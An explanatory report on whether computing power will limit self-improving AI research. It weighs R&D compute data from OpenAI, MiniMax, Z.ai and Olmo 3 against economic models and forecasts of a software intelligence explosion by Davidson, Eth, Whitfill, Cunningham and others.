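# Whether computing power will limit self-improving AI, and how societies could allocate it

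## What compute does in AI research, and when it is the binding constraint

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They measure it in arithmetic operations, in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in the electrical power the chips draw. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Data centres hold thousands of these chips.

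AI forecasters pay close attention to compute because AI systems now do part of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If that share keeps rising, a company could one day obtain research labour by running software, and forecasters disagree about what would then limit progress. Some expect a shortage of chips. Others think better software will make the existing chips go further, or expect the limit to be data, human judgement, or steps that faster computers can't speed up. The answer matters for policy because a company or government that decides who gets chips can control the pace of AI only to the extent that chips limit it.

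### What an AI company does with its chips

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model that a company deploys. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. In an October 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that this run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $350 million.

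Before the final training runs, researchers train small or partial models to compare ideas, such as a different mix of data, a new setting for the learning process, or the removal of a component to see whether it mattered. Some of these runs fail outright. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours of work on it, of which 82.2% went to development rather than to the final runs. The development share was lowest, at 68.5%, in pretraining, where a model learns from bulk text, because the final pretraining runs are so large. It reached 97.5% in the middle stage of training, where the team tried out many data recipes. An earlier project with a simpler pipeline had used only about half its compute for development. Morrison and colleagues attribute the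 rise to the number of stages, now at least six, each with its own choices to test.

Companies also use trained models as researchers. Running a trained model is called inference, and an AI agent that writes code, launches a test and reads the result uses chip time beyond what the test itself uses. In one Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for a family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The announcement doesn't give the starting share, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and OpenAI warns in it that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own.

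Serving customers also requires inference, and a chip can't be used for research while it is serving them. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The same analysis gives the most cited estimate of how a leading company splits its research compute. It starts from press reports of documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. They listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread in the accounts over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research compute costs in 2024, and $5 billion for research and development together. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost around $500 million, a tenth of that total. The reported figures include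 projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year assumption is a guess, but even if research compute had cost $1 billion instead of $2 billion, final runs would still make up only an eighth of the total.

One company's spending in one year may not be typical. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

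| Developer | Period | Compute for research and development | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI (Olmo 3) | whole project | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu had reason to expect a higher share at companies behind the frontier, which can copy what works and skip the failed attempts. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

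The figures for the three companies measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The spending outside final runs covers generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released, as well as experiments. The OpenAI figure is also getting old. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, about seven times its 2024 total, and nobody outside the company knows whether it still divides its compute the same way.

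### When an input binds

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but not that more chips would speed up research. That depends on which input is the binding constraint, meaning the one that would speed up progress most if it alone increased.

Suppose a team has 100 ideas a month but only enough chip time to test 20, and one tested idea in ten works. The team finds two improvements a month. If it hires more programmers and the list grows to 200 ideas, it still finds two, because it can still run only 20 tests. If it doubles its chips instead, it can run 40 tests and find four improvements, so chip time is the binding constraint.

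With five times the original chip time, the team can test all 100 ideas, and it finds ten improvements. Any chips beyond that sit idle, because the supply of ideas is now the constraint. But if the staff can interpret only 60 results a month, extra chips stop helping once the team can run 60 tests a month, even though 40 ideas remain untested.

The example holds fixed two things that good programmers can change: the chip time each test takes and the choice of ideas to test. Code that needs half the chip time doubles the number of tests the team can run, just as a second set of chips would. If experienced researchers can tell beforehand which 20 of the 100 ideas are promising, and one in five of those works, the team gets its four improvements with the old chips. Most of the disagreement over compute is about how much these two methods can achieve, and so how easily research labour can replace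 experiments.

Real projects run into these constraints. One stage of Olmo 3's training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. One group of chips generated the attempts and another updated the model. Morrison and colleagues report that the updating chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts, so adding more updating chips would not have helped. At Anthropic, human review of code became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing code in bulk.

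In principle, a company's budget can also show which input most limits its research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. An input that takes 60% of the budget would then add 0.6% to research effort for every extra 1%, and the largest item in the budget would be the binding constraint. The result holds only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. A company that has to wait for chips spends less on them than they are worth to it, so its budget understates how much chips limit its research. If companies misjudge how much an input adds to research, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than the input's actual effect.

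### Self-improvement without acceleration

The idea that machines might speed up their own development is much older than the present AI industry. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

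Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises establish that the next machine is better but not how much better, or how much work the improvement takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the problem to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron gives rise to more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it gives rise to fewer. The philosopher David Chalmers had already named the corresponding assumption about minds the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

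Suppose the first machine-designed machine is 10 points better than its designer on some scale of ability. If each gain makes possible another half as large, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 20. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good required, but no explosion follows. If each gain makes possible an equal one, ability rises in even steps. Ability accelerates only if each gain makes possible a larger one or the steps come faster.

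Later writers use separate terms for these outcomes, but they don't always define them the same way. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. This has already begun. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which has not happened in public view. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that no disclosed system even sets its own research agenda. The broad sense is more useful here because it covers partial automation.

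Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. AI progress has to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for something more extreme, capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.)

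Their model states the condition for acceleration exactly. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a given capability requires: when *A* doubles, the compute needed halves. Let *C* be the capability of AI systems, and write *Ȧ* for the amount by which *A* improves in a year. With all outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

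Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first subscript that results from a 1% rise in its second. The first term measures whether past discoveries make further ones easier or harder. The product represents the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms produce more capable models that then help improve the algorithms further.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level of efficiency. If the sum is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises the yearly improvement by a factor of only about 1.4, so the growth rate falls by about 30%. If the sum is 1.5, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of about 2.8, and the growth rate rises by about 40%.

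This condition can be met while humans still take part, and full automation does not guarantee it. Automation can strengthen the loop through AI, but the sum may still stay below one if new ideas become hard enough to find. In that case, automation can bring a single jump in the pace of research. A company that replaces 1,000 researchers with the equivalent of 10,000 will move faster, perhaps much faster, and then slow down again as each doubling of efficiency requires more effort than the last one supplied. Even a sum above one need not last. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most, and once AI has achieved that gain, this part of the loop can add nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Their rough calculation puts today's feedback below the threshold, though rising.

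A shortage of chips enters the condition through the product term. If research needs experiments and the number of chips is fixed, more capable AI researchers must still share the same number of tests, so each further gain in capability adds less to the rate of discovery. In the earlier example, the team with 100 ideas could run only 20 tests, and it could still run only 20 if it had 10,000 ideas.

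### Now, and once AI does the research

"Compute limits AI progress" can be a claim about companies today or about a future in which AI does the research. People often conflate the two claims, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

Anthropic points to human review and judgement about which problems matter as the current constraints on AI research. If AI becomes fully self-improving, it expects the pace to depend entirely on the availability of compute, "or the speed of discovering various efficiencies". In July 2026 OpenAI, referring to serving customers, described "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". The same chips can often be used for research, so this shortage may well squeeze research too, though how much depends on which use the company chooses to protect.

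The companies, at least, can test the present-day claim by measurement. Outsiders have little data, and Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. The claim about the future can't be tested by observation yet, so its supporters and critics rely on models and on trends from a period when people did most of the research.

Those trends may be misleading, because automating research changes how companies use chips. Today a company pays its researchers salaries and uses chips to run their tests. An automated company would also run its researchers on chips, so thinking and testing would compete for the same supply. If the team from the earlier example used half its chips to run AI researchers, it could run only ten tests a month, and one in five would have to succeed, rather than one in ten, to find the same two improvements. If the AI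 researchers choose tests well enough to beat that rate, or reduce the compute each test needs, progress speeds up on the same hardware. Otherwise, the company would have done better to keep all its chips for experiments, and its pace depends on how fast it can get more chips.

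## The case that compute sets the pace

People who expect compute to set the pace of AI progress usually accept that AI systems will take over most of the research, and their argument depends on it. They argue that once a company can get research labour by running software, it will have plenty of labour but too few chips to test the resulting ideas.

### From cheap labour to scarce experiments

A company that wants more human researchers has to find them, hire them and wait while they learn the job. If it has a model that can do the work, it only has to run more copies, and the chips that trained the model can run a huge number of them. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) guessed that training an AI system able to do any cognitive job would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that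 running one copy would take 10¹⁶ operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10²⁰ seconds, or about three trillion copies for a year. (With some further assumptions, Davidson got ten trillion.) Both inputs are guesses, but by his count only tens of thousands of people worked on advanced AI software, so the copies would outnumber them even if the result were a million times too high.

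Anthropic has already bought labour with compute on a small scale, in a safety project that used Claude agents. Two human researchers worked on the same problem as the agents for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results that Anthropic considered possible. The agents closed 97% of it, at about $22 of compute per hour of work. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. But Anthropic could have doubled the agents' hours by paying for twice the compute, while no company can double its research staff in a week.

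All this labour needs computing power to test its ideas. Davidson argues against the view that compute sets the pace in a later research note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where an imagined supporter of the view says of machine learning (ML): "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." The supporter concedes that researchers can make better use of each experiment, but only up to a point, beyond which having more AI systems write the code for new ones makes no difference.

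Anthropic describes most AI progress as incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In its account, the speed of this work depends mostly on how many experiments a team can run at once and how quickly it gets the results. Anthropic uses this to argue that AI can do such work without flashes of genius. But if progress consists mainly of trials, a company that can't run more of them can't go much faster, however good its AI researchers are at setting them up.

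In the earlier example, extra ideas did nothing for a team that had chip time for only 20 tests a month. The team still finds two improvements a month, or somewhat more if its new researchers design better tests. On the compute view, though, ideas get harder to find. When the team has used up the easy ones, perhaps only one tested idea in twenty works instead of one in ten, and it needs 40 tests to find the same two improvements. With a fixed stock of chips, its progress slows. It needs a growing number of tests to keep a steady pace, so supporters of this view expect the pace of AI progress to follow the *growth* of compute.

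### Davidson's framework and its forerunners

Forecasters used compute to predict AI long before anyone worried about having enough of it for experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method back to people such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with the human brain in operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to *train* a system like the brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050.

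Davidson built on Cotra's work by modeling how AI could speed up AI research. In his framework, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of algorithm quality, operations per dollar, and dollars spent. He guessed that an AI system able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do a fifth of them. If only people did the research, he expected effective compute to grow about tenfold every two years, which would close the gap in eight years. When he let AI systems take over research tasks as they became able to, the gap closed in five years in his best-guess simulation, and in a median of about three years across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions.

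Davidson's title calls the framework "compute-centric" because it uses compute to measure how far away capable AI is, without treating compute as the only limit. In the framework, experimental compute is the one input to software research that AI workers can't supply. Davidson warned that a shortage of it could hold back software progress, but he thought it more likely than not that this progress would accelerate by itself once AI could do all the research.

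By 2025 he was calling this shortage the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and he devoted a research note to it. He concluded that a fixed stock of chips might well cap the speed of software progress, but most likely at more than 30 times today's speed, so the cap would matter only late in an explosion. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%. That is a stricter test than the acceleration he had judged likely in 2023, so the lower probability doesn't show that he had become more sceptical. The main change was that he now thought the answer depended on how far labour can replace experiments.

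### A model with experiments as the only research input

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a forecast from the most extreme version of the compute view. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

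Let *H* be the time horizon, *T* training compute, *E* experimental compute and *A* algorithmic efficiency, with *Ȧ* again its yearly improvement. The model has two equations:

$$H = F(A\,T), \qquad \dot A \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda,\ \beta > 0$$

In the first equation, the time horizon is a function *F* of effective training compute. The second is a standard equation from the economics of growth, with experimental compute as the only input to research. Dividing it by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. So the better the algorithms are, the more experimental compute it takes to improve them by another 1%.

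For efficiency to grow steadily, *E*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β. In other words, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, the time horizon grows at

$$g_H = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1% more training compute. The 1 in the bracket comes from larger training runs and the λ/β from the better algorithms that experiments yield. Since both multiply *g*, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would keep improving, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before.

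The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues point out. Research labour doesn't appear in the second equation, so a million extra AI researchers would change nothing. In the condition for acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues derived, the loop through AI contributes zero and the remaining term is 1 − β, which is always below one. Whitfill and colleagues say the model is accurate only if compute is nearly the sole limit on research, or otherwise only until an explosion begins. The model therefore isn't evidence that no explosion will happen.

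The forecast needs ε to stay roughly constant as compute grows, so they tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Ten times the training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. Two families are not many, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. More importantly, the test bears only on the first equation, while the compute view depends on the second. The history from 2018 to 2025 can't settle the second because OpenAI's staff was growing as well as its compute.

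For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI agents then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029, the date implied by the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown. If extra training compute also brings diminishing returns, the delays lengthen, for example from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% success. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative.

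They also checked what happens when human researchers enter the second equation. Using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, they found that halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so the forecast changes little. But the labour in this check is OpenAI's human staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems made research labour grow tenfold a year, its contribution to algorithmic progress would be about five times as large. The check is therefore weak evidence about the case in dispute, where AI systems also do research.

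More recent figures also fit the model poorly. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons that doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, and noted that OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year. If time horizons and compute still grew together, compute growth should have accelerated just as much. But OpenAI's compute spending commitments for 2026 are about seven times its 2024 spending, which is growth of 2.6-fold a year. Even if a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, roughly the past trend, compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, hardly faster than before. The comparison is crude because the spending includes chips that serve customers, and because other companies contributed to the trend in time horizons.

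One explanation is that AI labour has begun to add something the model leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project prefers an explanation based on compute. From 2024, companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which had until then used only a small part of their training compute. They can't keep scaling it up that fast once it uses most of that compute, so he expects growth to fall back towards its long-run average.

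### When coding is no longer the limit

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a less extreme model in which labour matters, but coding labour matters less and less. In this model, research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and how much it learns from each. The number of experiments depends on both programmers and chips. How much the company learns depends on research judgement, which the forecasters call taste and which includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results.

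The simulated company first automates coding. This speeds up research as long as writing code is what holds up experiments. Once a shortage of chips holds them up instead, further improvements in coding matter less and less. In the second stage, AI systems acquire research judgement until they match the best human researcher. How long this takes depends partly on how scarce compute for experiments has become by then. In the third stage, the systems improve themselves without human help.

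From here on, the company can speed up on the same chips only by choosing better experiments. Whether that is enough depends on whether judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Under the forecasters' median assumptions, it falls slightly short. If judgement were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so if the first took six months, the fifth would take about a year. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings come faster and faster. Outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a takeoff that fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

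This supports a narrower claim than Whitfill and colleagues' equations do. Compute becomes the main limit on what faster coding can achieve, though better judgement might overcome that limit. The forecasters' earlier model had ignored experimental compute, and including it delayed their forecast of a superhuman coder by only about one year, out of a total shift of about five. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for roughly another year, and most of the rest came from new estimates of how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder arrives.

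The model may also exaggerate the shortage, because it doesn't allow a company with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives this as one reason he expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts. He puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%, though much of the difference comes from the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, which the model also omits.

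METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the model's 33 parameters to eight. In the median simulation, AI research and development passes 99% automation in late 2032. The paper suggests that current trends in compute and automation would probably produce extremely powerful AI even if coding were never fully automated and AI never developed superhuman research judgement. On that view, a growing supply of chips can drive a lot of progress without an intelligence explosion. But the 2032 date is based on compute growing at current rates, and the slower growth in OpenAI's projections would presumably push it back.

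### Moving chips from customers to research

AI companies use a great many chips to serve customers and could move them to research if experiments became valuable enough, so one objection is that these companies aren't short of chips. The usual reply is that moving chips gives research only a one-time jump in compute. If a company moved half its chips from customers to research, it would have fewer left to move the next year, and growth would again depend on getting new ones.

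In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and development. Had it stopped serving customers and moved all its inference compute to research, its research compute would have risen by 36%. If time horizons rise in proportion to research compute, as they roughly did at OpenAI up to 2025, that increase would have added about three months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time. The company would also have lost the revenue that helps pay for its next chips.

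The gain is larger for a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers. If it used nine tenths of them that way, switching them to research could increase its research compute tenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress by the same calculation. Davidson made a similar point in 2023 about the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run. He expected this share to triple every year once companies and governments recognized AI's value, until it reached a cap and the growth "stops having an effect". Before then, the effect could be dramatic, and it was one of the main causes of the takeoffs in his simulations that lasted less than a year. So the reply is evidence against reallocation sustaining fast progress for long, but it doesn't rule out a burst, which a company might time for when its AI systems become able to do the research themselves.

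After that, more experiments require more chips, and the limit is the factories that make them and the power stations that run them. Anthropic acknowledges that the binding constraint "could be in the supply chain, not the model", and mentions chip fabrication, power grid expansion, the connections between chips and a sudden shock to supply. But it places these in a scenario where AI progress stalls, which it thinks unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. This curve is weak evidence against the compute view, since compute was growing exponentially over the same years. If compute sets the pace, the curve should bend only after compute growth slows, which on OpenAI's 2025 projections happens around 2028.

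## The case that software can accelerate on fixed compute

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could speed up even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Once AI systems can do all the research that goes into better AI software, a better algorithm would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would find the next better algorithm. Most proposals for governing AI track or regulate hardware, and Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would quickly make these measures outdated.

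### The loop and its threshold

A toy model that measures progress in research papers illustrates the loop. At first, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the computing power a researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress keeps slowing.

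Now suppose the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Improvements still get harder to find, but the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern never stopped, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so physical limits must stop it at some point. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

The general version uses the same equation from growth economics as Whitfill and colleagues, with research effort *R* in place of experimental compute:

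$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make as algorithmic efficiency *A* rises. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to efficiency, because doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

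$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ/β exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises and progress accelerates, while a ratio below 1 makes the growth rate fall. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, that factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the sixth takes three months. With λ = 0.8, the factor is about 1.15, so the second doubling takes 6.9 months and the sixth takes a year.

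The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more cumulative research effort. Even with a return below 1, automation can bring a large one-time jump in the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and the return were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to what better software and more chips now achieve together.

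In practice, the number of chips will probably keep growing, and Eth and Davidson expect this to make an intelligence explosion more likely. It could if AI also made chip production accelerate, but steady growth in chips doesn't change the threshold in the equation. It does change what happens below the threshold. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to chips times efficiency, efficiency eventually grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as the stock of chips, or four times as fast with λ = 0.8 and β = 1. Progress then continues at a pace set by the growth of compute, without fizzling out or exploding.

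### Estimates of the return

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so Eth and Davidson estimate the return using data from years when people did the work. They compare how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Their best data come from Epoch AI's study of image recognition between 2012 and 2022, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The study's median estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates from similar studies were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

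These studies leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, and they don't fully count new abilities. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put the return at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower that estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical data come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. The lower range straddles the threshold, so the case depends heavily on the size of that reduction.

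There are good reasons to make it large. If extra chips made many of the discoveries possible, a calculation based on the number of researchers overstates what the researchers contributed. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale, and with a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scales to explore. A further weakness of the image recognition study is that it measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the loop depends on AI researchers that need less compute to run or are better at their work.

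Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting experimental compute as research effort. They assume algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, while staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled, which puts the return at about 1. But estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, and the highest they list, tenfold a year, would imply a return of about 2.1.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, to conclude that today's feedback falls short of the threshold. With a return of 1, acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain in ECI raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, or about 9% per ECI point since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But with a return of 2.1, the threshold would drop to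 about 7%, so the uncertainty about past algorithmic progress could reverse their conclusion. The 9% also comes from a company where human researchers still do much of the work, while Eth and Davidson's argument concerns what happens after AI has replaced them.

### From the threshold to a forecast

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the argument into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its chips stay fixed. They guess that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that jump, the return to research determines whether it speeds up further. They reach their median return in steps:

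| Step | Return after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from the image recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| Count the extra value of more capable researchers, beyond having more copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for experimental compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for the loss of easy discoveries at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Allow for progress that makes later gains harder before full automation | 1.2 |

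The second row matters most. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers, because the company can train a better model as well as run more copies. They chose 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without this step, their procedure would give a return of about 0.6, well below the threshold.

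Even a return of 1.2 would accelerate progress only gently under their median assumptions. They expect many researchers working in parallel to duplicate effort, and they attribute only half of software progress to research labour. Each doubling of software then takes about 97% as long as the last, so software has to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubles. In the example with β = 1 and λ = 1.2, the return was the same but the pace doubled after only five doublings.

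Davidson and Houlden's simulations give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software. They assume that chips and software each supplied half of those gains, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of the total. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

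The 60% forecast could come true without a software intelligence explosion. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that rate, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall AI progress. Much of the forecast therefore depends on the initial jump, for which the evidence is thin. It includes a survey of five researchers, whose guesses about the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate for at least a while after the jump is also about 60%.

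Software can't improve forever, so the simulations include a ceiling and let the return fall steadily to zero as software approaches it. If the return starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress then slows. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated systems. To get this range, they compared the compute used to train such a system with an estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning, then guessed how far an ideal learner could outperform the brain. They admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

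Training time could also slow the loop, because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose thirtyfold, for example, the company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Forethought's results hardly changed when the simulations included this trade-off.

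Experiments are harder to deal with. The simulations assume that more research labour can always speed up progress on fixed experimental compute, though with diminishing returns. If a shortage of experiments caps the pace of progress instead, the forecast is too high.

### Can the same chips support more research?

Davidson's earlier Forethought note on compute bottlenecks gives several reasons to expect any such cap to be high. One is that research needs chips only to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes, at least for a team that keeps testing models of the same ability.

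A sceptic can answer that the useful tests are those close in size to the largest models, so they need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that the number of such tests the world's AI chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, which is good evidence that research doesn't need a constant supply of near-frontier tests. But the total compute available for smaller tests kept growing, so this history can't show what happens when that growth stops.

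Evidence also suggests that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a company has enough training compute to use it, so capability stalls on fixed chips no matter how good the researchers are. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected compute to grow. If so, a company with fixed chips could look for different ones.

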